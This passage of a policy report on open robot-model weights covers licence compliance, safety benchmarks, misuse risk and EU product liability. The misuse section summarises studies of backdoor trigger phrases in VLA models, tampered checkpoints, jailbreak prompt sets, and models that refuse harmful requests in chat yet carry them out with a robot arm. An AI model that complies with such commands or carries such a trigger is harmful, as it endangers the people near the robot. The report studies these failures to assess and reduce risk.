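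*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing models with altered versions of them. In 320,065 such pairs, the licence changed 15% of the time, usually to a looser one. When the Gemma licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some changes will have been lawful, because an owner may relicense its own model, but few of the people altering Gemma could have had that right.

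Safety warnings probably disappear in the same way. The study found that an altered model's card was on average half as long as the original's, and that about 30% of the cards contained a phrase showing that software had generated them. A shortened card could easily omit NVIDIA's warning about functional safety.

Neither study looked at robot models separately, and the robot examples are mixed. The conversions of π0 and π0.5 still refer to Google's terms, but one re-upload of NVIDIA's README for N1.7 lacks the metadata where a licence tag normally goes. The tag can be missing from the original too, as in an early copy of NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1-2B* card.

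Permissive licences require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice, but Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found that 95.8% of 4,077 permissively labelled models lacked the licence text, as SmolVLA did at first. Among applications built on models with complete documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice. Jewitt and colleagues warn that such use may fall outside the licence and expose the user to a copyright claim. However, a developer that had advertised its model as Apache 2.0 would have trouble suing someone who relied on that label.

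### Why companies may comply anyway

Licences can still deter companies that want investors, large customers or a buyer. These companies will have to answer questions about the software in their products, and a research-only model in a commercial robot would be awkward to explain.

Some firms ask about the licence terms on NVIDIA's forum before acting. Besides park10, who asked before building a product on GR00T N1, a research team asked in *Clarification on GR00T License* whether it could send a business partner its reports on fine-tuning the model. The partner would not have received the weights. The first reply missed the point, so the team asked again, and NVIDIA's staff confirmed that it could share the reports.

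The *rskill* package goes further and describes the non-commercial GR00T models as blocked, apparently in commercial settings. NVIDIA also seems to think its old terms held companies back, since it said N1.7 "removes the licensing barrier" to deployment.

This evidence is one-sided because a firm that ignores the licence has no reason to ask about it on a public forum. The GitHub figures are also inconclusive, since they cover published code and robot makers usually keep their products' code private.

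Some clauses also deter people better than others. Companies have mainly asked whether they may sell something, but a firm could obey the ban on selling GR00T N1 and still run it in its own laboratory beside people, with no force limit on the arm. A person who wants to injure someone with a robot already risks prison, and losing a licence to a free model is unlikely to deter them.

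## Safety research that open robot weights have made possible

Most people who download robot weights want a working robot, but some researchers have used them to study how the models fail, and a few have trained the models to behave more safely. This work supports publishing weights only where it required having them. Researchers who only run a model and observe its behaviour could use a hosted one. Retraining a model requires either the weights or a developer willing to do the training, and studying its internal calculations requires access nearly equivalent to having the weights.

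### Moving the camera and changing the words

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models on the simulated LIBERO tasks. They changed one thing at a time, such as the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Object layout |
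|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

π0 almost always failed when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. A camera on the robot's wrist helped a good deal. When Fei and colleagues used a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one, its success rate after a camera change fell from 59.7% to 16.8%.

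OpenVLA-OFT coped well with new wording, apparently because it made little use of the instructions. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object. A robot like this might not respond if someone told it to leave the hot pan alone and take the cold one.

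Newer models do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that π0.5 scored 85.7% across the benchmark's changes, 2.1 points behind the new model it introduces. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent model scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on 10,030 altered versions, without extra training. The 2025 figures for π0 are therefore a poor guide to current models, although one failure in every five to seven attempts is still a lot for a robot near people.

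None of these tests required the weights, since the researchers changed only the models' inputs. But running ten models once on all 10,030 variants would take about 100,000 simulated attempts, which could be expensive or impossible through an interface that charges for use or limits it.

Other researchers have found that deliberately crafted inputs can misdirect open policies, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026).

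### Finishing the task unsafely

A robot can put the bottle on the shelf and still slam it into the wood on the way. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how often this happens with 24 policies, including π0.5, GR00T N1.7, SmolVLA and Xiaomi-Robotics-1. They left the simulated tasks unchanged and checked each recorded run against eight kinds of limit, wherever the limit made sense for the task. For example:

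- Contact force must stay below 200 newtons.
- Objects that are not part of the task may move no more than 5 millimetres.
- The robot may tilt an object it is carrying by no more than 15 degrees.

Fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, but they broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of their runs. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke a limit. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, at 81.9%, but nearly half of its successes were unsafe, and it ranked sixth of nine for safety.

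Some of these violations may be due more to the task than to the robot. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a limit. The simulator measures brief impacts imprecisely and contains no people. A limit of 200 newtons is forty times the force at which the puzzle-building arm described earlier stops, so a run that counts as safe in the simulator could still hurt someone.

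There is some evidence from real robots. Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs on an SO-101 arm were unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026), which covers a separate set of tasks, reports that unsafe behaviour seen in simulation also occurred on a physical robot. It also found that more demonstrations of the same kind did not make policies safer on tasks they had not mastered. This matters to users of open models, who usually record more demonstrations when a fine-tuned model performs badly.

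Fan and colleagues could score the policies from recordings alone, but they needed the weights for their next experiment. They collected 1,600 runs by π0.5 and selected 607 pairs in which both runs started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. They then trained the model to prefer the safe run in each pair. Averaged over three training attempts, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. With 200 test runs, chance could shift the 85.0% figure by about 5 points either way, but safety improved in all three attempts.

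### Training a policy to avoid hazards

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, made safety part of the training objective. They started with SPOC, a policy that had learned to find and fetch objects in simulated homes. Their simulator recorded a cost each time the robot did something dangerous, such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle it had seen earlier or touching a lit stove. Training then aimed to solve

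$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le b$$

where $J$ is the expected reward for completing tasks with policy $\pi$, $C$ is the expected total safety cost and $b$ is a budget. In practice, the training maximises $J - \lambda C$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes, so that safety counts for more while the robot is over budget.

The researchers set the budget for safety cost, which rises by 1 with each recorded violation, at 20% of the cost for FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success. The resulting policy had 83.58% less safety cost than FLaRe and succeeded slightly more often. It still committed many violations on the hardest task, finding an object and picking it up, where the cost fell from about 43 to about 8 per attempt.

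The safety-trained policy was also safer on tasks that every model failed, with an average cost of 2.20 compared with 71.68 for FLaRe. But its safety depended on practising around hazards. When the researchers trained in simple one-room scenes without them, the cost of the object-finding task rose from 1.85 to 5.01.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a two-armed physical robot, and they say it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They give no figures for this trial, so almost all the evidence for the method comes from simulation.

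SafeVLA's data, models and test environment are public, and others have built on them. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) estimate whether the robot can still avoid a hazard from its current position. If it can, they train only for the task. If it can't, they train only for getting back to safety. They report 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average over five test environments, with a success rate 13 percentage points higher. One of the five environments used a version of OpenVLA.

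*VLSA* (2025) adds a separate layer, which needs no training, to enforce safety constraints while the robot runs. Such a layer works on the policy's output commands, so a customer of a hosted model could probably use one too.

### Reading and steering a policy from inside

Some research is impossible without access to the model's internals. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for parts of OpenVLA and π0-FAST that correspond to ideas such as "slow" or "up". They studied the feed-forward layers, which add up a large number of fixed patterns:

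$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, each $w_i$ is a fixed pattern in the weights, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the input activates it. The researchers worked out which words each pattern favoured and grouped patterns that favoured related words. They then set $f_i$ to a fixed number for one group, such as the patterns for "slow", while the model was running. This changes the robot's behaviour without retraining.

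In simulation, researchers ran OpenVLA on ten tasks, with ten runs per task in each setting. The arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. They also tried π0-FAST on a real industrial arm after fine-tuning it on 75 demonstrations of one task and 120 of another. The "low" group made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and it had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" groups changed almost nothing.

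The real-arm speed test is limited evidence because the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, which the researchers compared with the commands the steered model would have sent. They also warn that a group of patterns may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Steering is therefore not yet dependable as a safety control, but a working version could let an operator slow a robot down around children without collecting new data.

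This kind of work may also explain why models ignore instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that researchers could identify what an instruction referred to from the model's internal activity, with over 99% accuracy. The fault therefore appears to occur later, when the model turns that information into movement. If so, a better language model in the backbone would not fix it. The research is at an early stage. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), nobody had previously systematically studied how different changes to an instruction affect a VLA's internal computation.

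### Blind comparisons on real robots

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, tested seven policies on real arms at seven universities. All the universities used the DROID set-up. An evaluator chose a task, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were, scored their progress and said which was better. The researchers turned these preferences into a ranking, much as chess players get ratings. In the simplest version,

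$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

where $\theta$ is a policy's skill and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Their own version also allows for the difficulty of each task, because two policies look alike when a task is too easy or too hard for both.

The evaluators checked the method by running all seven policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the 612 blind comparisons matched these full results more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. π0-FAST, fine-tuned for DROID, performed best.

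Three of the researchers, Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, also co-wrote the π0 paper, and others worked at NVIDIA, so the study was not fully independent of the developers, though blind testing reduces the risk of bias. A bigger limitation for safety research is that the evaluators judged progress and preference, not safety, so a policy could rank highly and still knock over a glass on its way to the target.

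The evaluators never received the weights. Each policy ran on a remote server, which received camera images from the evaluator's computer and sent back commands. Atreya and colleagues point out that companies could have proprietary models tested this way without sharing them. They noticed little delay on the slow tabletop tasks they chose, but expect faster tasks to need a model that runs at least partly on site.

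### How much of this required open weights

| Study | What the researchers did | Least access they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Ran models in altered scenes | Many queries |
| Fan and colleagues, scoring | Checked recorded runs against limits | Queries and the simulator's records |
| Fan and colleagues, retraining | Trained π0.5 to prefer safe runs | Weights, or a training service that accepts such pairs |
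| Zhang and colleagues | Retrained SPOC in a simulator | Weights, in practice |
| Häon and colleagues | Changed internal activity during a run | Weights |
| Atreya and colleagues | Compared policies blind on real arms | Queries |

The case for open weights is therefore stronger for repairing and understanding models than for discovering that they fail. Even so, anyone could download most of the models in these tests. Researchers can find failures by querying a closed model only if its owner allows it.

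Publishing weights also lets researchers work without asking permission and lets others repeat the work on the same model. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model between two experiments. With π0, a laboratory that doubts the 6.6% figure can download the same checkpoint and run the test again.

### Do the findings apply to closed models?

Whether closed models share this failure depends on its cause. Fan and colleagues suggest that unsafe successes arise because developers train models to copy demonstrated movements, with no penalty for excessive force or for disturbing other objects. Every model they tested had the fault, so a closed model trained in a similar way would probably have it too. Google has done further safety work on Gemini Robotics 2.5, which may do better.

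The effects of moving a camera are harder to generalise. After the same changes, π0 succeeded 15.8% of the time and π0-FAST 66.4%, although the same company built both on the same backbone. If results for one of these models predict the other's so poorly, we can't infer much about Gemini Robotics from either. The same test can be used on other models, but somebody has to run it on each one.

Findings about particular internal patterns transfer least well to other models. Häon and colleagues found that a pattern's meaning can shift between models and even between tasks. Google's engineers could apply the same technique to their own weights, but the "slow" patterns in OpenVLA would not help them.

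### Whether developers have used the research

Other researchers have clearly used this work. Within about a year of LIBERO-Plus's release, developers were reporting new models' scores on it, and Tayal and Nambi used SafeVLA as the baseline for their own method. It is harder to tell whether any company has changed a product in response, since a company could adopt a method without crediting anyone.

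Model cards and other documentation are easier to check. The independent results agree with Physical Intelligence's warnings about its ALOHA and DROID checkpoints. However, the company published the ALOHA warning with the original release, months before LIBERO-Plus appeared, so that warning cannot be a response to the study.

Fan and colleagues' limits could supply the thresholds missing from NVIDIA's advice on testing GR00T N1.7. NVIDIA could also add to the model's card their finding that it achieved 94.2% success on LIBERO but stayed within the limits in only 72.0% of runs. A buyer who saw both numbers would have a much better idea of how much protection to add.

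### What outsiders can establish about Gemini Robotics

Most published results on Gemini Robotics come from Google, and outsiders can check some models more fully than others. Anyone with an API account can query Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model, and run the public ASIMOV-Jailbreak prompts on it. This would be useful because press reports give two different figures for how well the model resists those prompts. Google's 2025 API terms forbid bypassing safety features, which a jailbreak test attempts to do, so a careful researcher would get Google's written consent first.

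Outsiders cannot query the action models unless Google accepts them as testers or partners. A tester with an On-Device checkpoint could move the camera, change the lighting, measure contact forces and compare the results with Google's. It is unclear whether the tester could publish the results, because the agreement is not public. Everyone else has to rely on Google's reports and videos, so they cannot check Google's safety figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5 or see the collision rates for On-Device 2.

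### Access for researchers without publication

Google could allow independent tests without releasing weights. Gemini Robotics 2.5 already runs in the cloud, so Google could connect it to a network like RoboArena's and let evaluators compare it with π0.5 in blind tests. Google would probably have to fine-tune the model for the DROID arm first. Physical Intelligence could do the same with the models behind its API.

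Such a scheme would need a few rules to be of much use. The company should keep the tested version fixed for the length of the study and let researchers publish unfavourable results. Someone else should choose the tasks, since a company that sees them in advance could train its model for them. Researchers would also have to record forces and collisions, which RoboArena's scores don't include.

Repairing a closed model is harder for outsiders. Google's toolkit already fine-tunes On-Device on recordings that testers upload, and Google could extend it to accept pairs of safe and unsafe runs like those Fan and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues' kind of retraining would be harder to support, because the model's weights have to be updated over millions of steps of practice in a simulator. For interpretability research, a company could invite researchers to work on its premises or build an interface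 for reading and altering the model's internal activity. Either would take staff time, and the company could still turn down researchers it expected to be critical.

These limits are a good reason to keep some capable models fully open, but they do not mean that every developer must publish its newest one. Researchers learned a great deal from OpenVLA, a 2024 model, and from SPOC, which is not among the leading commercial models. Open models still need to be fairly recent, as the gap between π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus shows. Physical Intelligence currently releases π0.5 openly and keeps π0.7 behind an API. This practice could serve safety research quite well if the company keeps releasing older models as newer ones replace them and lets outsiders test the hosted ones.

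## Physical misuse: what an open policy adds for an attacker

Fan and colleagues used the open weights of π0.5 to teach it safer movements. An attacker could use the same weights to teach it dangerous ones, and Physical Intelligence could not stop them. How much that matters depends on what the attacker could do without the weights. A person who wants to injure someone or wreck a machine already has many ways to try, most of which cost less than a robot.

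### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference marginal risk. It is the extra danger from deliberate misuse of an open model, beyond what older technology or closed models already allow. They wrote about models that produce text and images, but their six steps also work for robots:

1. Name the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
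2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also analyzed two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people with no skill in photo editing produce such images and there were already victims.

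A VLA would resemble the second case if an unskilled person could download one and immediately cause harm with it. The framework is not enough to decide whether to publish a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### What attackers can already do

| Threat | Likely attacker | Means that need no open VLA | Existing defences |
|---|---|---|---|
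| Harm to a person by a nearby robot | Someone who owns the robot or has taken control of it | Remote control, a scripted movement, an ordinary weapon | Force limits, emergency stops, criminal law |
| Sabotage or theft at a site | An insider, a criminal group, a hostile state | Drones, hacking, a bribed employee | Locks, guards, cameras, network security |
| Dangerous laboratory work | Someone with equipment and a harmful aim | Trained people, scripted laboratory machines | Controls on materials, staff vetting, inspections |

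Criminals already use remotely operated machines. Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* cites a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, that drone pilots sell their services online, a trade it calls "crime-at-a-distance". Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* adds that recent wars, including the war in which Ukraine used ArduPilot, drove many of the advances criminals are now adopting. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on risks and policy, notes that armies have deployed AI-controlled drones with lethal intent, although fully autonomous military robots are not yet common in combat.

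According to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, police still have limited means to counter criminal use of drones at scale. An attacker who can hire a drone pilot therefore has little need for a robot arm controlled by an open VLA. However, police already struggling with drones would also have to deal with any new kind of attack that open VLAs made possible. Robotics experts who spoke to The Verge doubted that criminals would take up robots as quickly as Europol imagines.

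### How often an open policy succeeds

A robot is of little use to an attacker if it usually fails. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026) introduced RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks. In a typical task, a robot arm has to put an apple and an orange on a plate and then a banana in a bowl. Each model attempts every task ten times, without prior training on it.

Runway reports that its own open model, Praxis-1, succeeded in 46.2% of these attempts and π0.5 in 28.0%. Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA found the same figure for π0.5.

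Most harmful jobs would take several steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and one step does not affect the next, its chance of completing $n$ steps in a row is $p^n$. For three steps:

$$0.462^3 \approx 0.10 \qquad 0.280^3 \approx 0.02$$

Praxis-1 would therefore complete three steps in a row in about 10% of attempts, and π0.5 in about 2%. To complete all three 90% of the time, a model would need a success rate of about 96.5% on each step.

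The calculation is crude because steps are seldom independent. A dropped object can spoil later steps, which lowers the chance of success. But the average also mixes easy tasks with hard ones. If π0.5 always succeeded on 28% of the tasks and never on the rest, it would complete the same task three times running 28% of the time. Its actual results vary widely. On two simple tasks with a banana, it succeeded 85% to 100% of the time when the lighting, background or table changed. On the most complex tasks it scored 13.5%, and when instructions were vague its overall score fell to 15.3%.

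The simulator also covers only rigid objects on a table. Yang and colleagues found that it ranked four models in the same order as RoboArena's blind tests on real arms. That supports using the benchmark to compare models, but it does not show that π0.5 would succeed 28% of the time on a real table.

### Why fine-tuning on one task does better

RoboLab tests whether a model can identify from an instruction which object to take, then find a movement that suits an unfamiliar scene. A model fine-tuned on one job sees nearly the same objects from the same camera each time, and mostly has to repeat a movement from its training with small adjustments.

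*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of attempts after fine-tuning on the simulated LIBERO tasks. At that rate, it would have about a 91% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its success rate fell to 20.8% when the objects swapped places, and to 0.75% on a new task in a familiar scene, because it tended to carry on with the task it had learned there.

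Success rates on real robots are lower than the LIBERO score suggests. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested π0.5 on four real tasks, with 40 to 200 demonstrations for each, and found success rates from 33.3% to 85.0%. The average of 61.4% would give about a 23% chance of three successes in a row. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that another model succeeded 92.5% of the time on four short tasks close to its training data, such as pressing a button, but only 50% of the time at folding a towel. Both figures are based on ten attempts per task.

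An attacker who can rehearse one movement in one place could end up with a fairly dependable robot, but could not count on it somewhere unfamiliar.

### Harm to a person by a nearby robot

The attacker probably lives or works near the victim and controls the robot, so they can rehearse. But fine-tuning usually starts with a person steering the arm through the movement dozens of times. Anyone who can do that can already operate the robot remotely, and could cause the harm that way without training a model.

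A fine-tuned policy would let the robot act without an operator, which could help an attacker who wants to be elsewhere or to run several robots at once. A scripted movement offers the same advantage if the victim's position is predictable, so the policy adds something only when the position varies. Current models become unreliable in that case, and many are also slow to react when a person moves because of the delay between action chunks.

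The harm an attacker can do with a robot depends more on the robot's strength than on its software. A large humanoid pushes far harder than an SO-101, whichever model each runs. Force limits protect people from the humanoid only if the attacker can't change them, and an attacker who owns the robot often can. Someone who hijacks another person's robot, for instance through a remote-access service like the one on Unitree's Go1, controls it directly and doesn't need a VLA.

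For now, an open VLA probably adds very little to this threat. The main exception would be a strong robot that is already in the home and can follow an unfamiliar harmful instruction without demonstrations.

### Sabotage or theft at a site

Outsiders usually cannot rehearse at the warehouse or factory they want to attack. Their robot would face unfamiliar rooms, lighting and objects, so the 46.2% and 28.0% scores are a better guide to its chances of success than the results after fine-tuning. Even those scores overstate its chances, because a tabletop arm doesn't have to move through a building. A drone with a human pilot copes with new surroundings much better. A robot that fails partway through an attack also leaves evidence behind.

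An insider could record demonstrations on site, but an employee with that access can usually take the goods or damage the machine by hand. A policy might help an insider who wanted the damage to look like an ordinary robot fault, but it adds only a little, because changing a setting in the robot's existing program could have the same effect.

Open distribution creates one route that remote control and drones do not. An attacker could publish a tampered checkpoint and wait for companies to install it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a VLA inherits a hidden trigger phrase from its language model and drops its safety behaviour whenever the phrase appears in an instruction. Closed models could also inherit such a trigger, because their developers train on large amounts of web data too. But a stranger can distribute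 an altered copy under a plausible name only if the model is open. The safeguards against a backdoor in Chinese weights, above all limits outside the model, also help here.

### Assistance with dangerous laboratory work

Laboratory work needs a different comparison, because a lack of practical skill may be what stops most people. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which the language models of the time gave people little more access to information about biological attacks than the internet did. They add that information may not be the main barrier. If the main barrier is manual skill, a capable robot could help an attacker more than a chatbot could.

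One system has begun to show some of the necessary abilities. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, to control robots. When they asked it to test whether a solution was alkaline, it chose phenolphthalein, which turns pink in an alkaline solution, over iodine and ethanol. This is a harmless school experiment, and the model succeeded only after the researchers had described the robot and the task to it in detail. A conventional VLA such as π0.5 seldom reasons in this way.

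These systems are still far from completing longer procedures reliably. If each step succeeded 92.5% of the time, the best real-robot average above, a robot would complete 20 steps in a row without help only about 21% of the time. A person could watch and correct it, but would need much of the skill the robot was supposed to replace. A spill could also injure the attacker before any attack took place.

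Scripted laboratory machines already repeat measured movements more precisely than a VLA does, and they can take instructions from a language model. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) cites Coscientist, an earlier system that planned and carried out chemical experiments by itself. An attacker would still have to obtain the materials, and an open policy does not help evade controls on them.

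The marginal risk therefore looks low at present, but this is the least certain of the three estimates because none of these studies measured whether a robot policy helps a novice do laboratory work. The possible harm is also much larger than in the other two cases, so even a small increase in an attacker's chance of success would matter.

### Whether a closed model would refuse

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend comparing open models with closed ones, and warn against assuming that closed models are safer. This comparison matters more now that general-purpose models can control a robot arm directly. Tang and colleagues note that agents built on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's hosted model, have outperformed the best earlier policies on RoboLab. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) calls the model's success there moderate, and adds that even simple tasks take far more time and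 money than a business could accept. An attacker with an unfamiliar task might therefore do better with a closed model, if speed and cost did not matter.

The owner of a hosted model can train it to refuse, but refusals often disappear when the model controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested this with RoboHarm, a set of five tasks for a two-armed robot. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text refused none in 201 trials on the robot. Only one task is openly violent, and it uses a doll. The other four sound ordinary and become dangerous because of what is in the scene, so in some trials the models may have complied because they didn't recognize the danger.

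Sun and Zhang also found no refusals across three OpenAI models and 36 simulated tasks. The robot completed half of the deliberately harmful tasks with GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort and all of them at its highest. The paper's percentages imply at most eight such tasks, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. But *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports that, on RoboHarm, Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions and stabbed a baby doll in 17 of 20 attempts. Differences in the prompts or in the software around the model might explain the gap.

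If hosted models seldom refuse, publishing an open one removes less protection than it seems to. But the owner of a hosted model can still keep records, close an attacker's account, and improve refusals for every user at once. None of this is possible with a copy of π0.5 on an attacker's computer.

### Recorded cases

The research and police reporting cited here describe no case of someone deliberately hurting a person with an open robot policy. The harmful outcomes reported by Sun and Zhang and in RoboHarm occurred in experiments. The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened, since none of these works is a systematic search of news or incident records, and a witness may not know what software a robot was running.

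For sexual images, Kapoor and colleagues could point to real incidents with open models. An estimate of robot misuse has to rely instead on tests of ability and on reasoning about what an attacker would choose.

### Defences that would still work with open weights

Developers can add safeguards around a model, but an attacker with the weights can leave them out. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* describes an optional safety check that examines the instruction while the robot is working. The software it studies already blocked movements that were too fast or out of bounds, but did not check whether the robot should do the job at all. The optional check could stop a careless user or a child, and perhaps someone who gives orders to another person's robot, but not an owner who can edit the software.

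Limits in a robot's firmware are harder to remove than limits in an open model, especially on a commercial machine whose maker controls updates. Makers of strong household robots could set a maximum force and speed in firmware, whichever model the buyer installs. People who build their own robots could ignore such limits, but most home-made arms are weak. Laboratories and factories also control access and materials. None of these defences depends on recognising a particular model.

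Kapoor and colleagues think it is feasible to crack down on image models made specifically for abuse, even though nobody can recall the general models they are built on. Hosting sites could likewise remove a robot checkpoint advertised for hurting people. They would have trouble catching one with an innocent label, because a reviewer can't tell from the weights what the robot will do. A harmful checkpoint would also spread less easily than an image model, since it normally works only with the robot and camera arrangement it was trained on.

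### How the risk could grow

The marginal risk is low today but may rise. Sinha and colleagues argue that as robots become more capable, "the attack surface scales with their skill repertoire". They describe misuse as a spectrum from testing which requests a robot will carry out to deliberate weaponisation. Each new skill adds opportunities for misuse at both ends of that spectrum.

Open models are improving quickly. On RoboLab, the original π0 scored 5.0%, and Praxis-1, whose weights came out 21 months later, scored 46.2%.

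The need for demonstrations is also falling, and collecting them is one of the main obstacles for an unskilled attacker. Tang and colleagues trained their model entirely in simulation. On the test of a new task in a familiar scene, it succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 0.75% for π0.5. It also completed 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that was new to it, though its simulated training had included both tasks used in those trials. The model is slow, taking about four seconds to reason before each move on fast hardware and longer on a home computer.

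Robots are also moving closer to people. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* points out that factories reduce danger by keeping people away from robots, which is impossible when the robot does housework or nursing. A strong humanoid in a bedroom gives an attacker opportunities that an arm in a cage does not. Nobody can recall published weights, so someone could later adapt a model that is harmless on today's cheap arms to run on a much stronger machine.

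These arguments are sound, but they describe the future and do not show that the weights published so far have made attacks easier. A few observations would:

- In a controlled trial, novices attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous job, some with an open policy and others with remote control or a script. The risk would be rising if the first group did clearly better, particularly in a room they had not seen before.
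- An open model succeeds on unfamiliar real tasks about 96% of the time without new demonstrations, which is roughly what three dependable steps in a row require.
- People share checkpoints made for harm that work on a common household robot without further training. This would be the closest parallel to the image models.
- A police investigation finds that an attacker used an open policy for something that remote control or a script could not have done.

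Researchers could run the trial now, and RoboLab already provides part of the second measurement. The last observation requires investigators to examine the robot's computer and record which model it ran.

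## Who is liable when a robot built on open weights causes harm

Accidents with open robot models are more likely than attacks, and an injured person will want to know who has to pay. Suppose a German company downloads π0.5, fine-tunes it on its own recordings and builds it into an arm that packs boxes. It sells one to a warehouse in March 2027. Months later, a forklift bumps the shelf that holds one of the arm's cameras, and the arm swings to the wrong place and breaks a worker's wrist. The maker had set the arm's force limit at 200 newtons, and the warehouse had switched off a light curtain because it kept stopping the arm.

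An injured worker could seek compensation from the robot maker, the publisher of the weights, the website that hosts them or her employer. Her best claim in both Europe and the United States is against the robot maker. The publisher's liability is much less settled.

### The robot maker

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, including the arm. It takes effect through national laws, so a worker in a country that adopts its version late might have to rely on the old rules.

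The worker doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. She has to prove her injury, a defect in the arm and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Nobody can point to the faulty number in a weights file, but the Directive gives her some help. Unless the maker proves otherwise, a court must presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence after she has made a plausible case;
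- the arm broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury;
- the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text of the same law before signature, gives machine learning as an example of such difficulty in its recitals (explanatory notes). A claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The recitals also make a manufacturer responsible for harm from a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour, so arguing that the model did something it was never taught is a poor defence.

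The maker could instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult here, because Fei and colleagues had shown in 2025 that π0 performs much worse when the camera is moved. Public research on open models makes this defence harder for everyone who builds on them.

The worker's own carelessness could reduce what the maker owes her, but the missing light curtain would not, because another party's fault does not count against her. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, and it does not cover property used solely for work, so the warehouse could not use it to claim for crushed stock.

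### The publisher of the weights

Physical Intelligence published π0.5 in September 2025, more than a year before the new rules began to apply, so its liability probably depends on the 1985 rules. Under those rules, it was uncertain whether software was a product. SmolVLA, GR00T N1.7, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Praxis-1 also came out before the new rules applied. The worker could argue that each download is a new product, like each car from an assembly line, but no court appears to have decided this for model weights.

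If Physical Intelligence had first published π0.5 in January 2027, the worker would have to get past three obstacles.

The first question is whether weights are a product. The European Union now counts software as one, and the recitals include AI systems and software that runs in the cloud but exclude information and "the mere source code of software". A court would probably treat the openpi release as software, because the repository also contains the program that runs the model, and the program and weights together determine the arm's movements. A publisher might still argue that the weights are information because they are a list of numbers.

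The exclusion for free and open-source software applies when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The recitals extend this to software on open repositories and, in principle, to software from non-profit organisations. The exclusion would therefore usually cover a university that published a VLA under Apache 2.0, or a non-profit institute such as Ai2.

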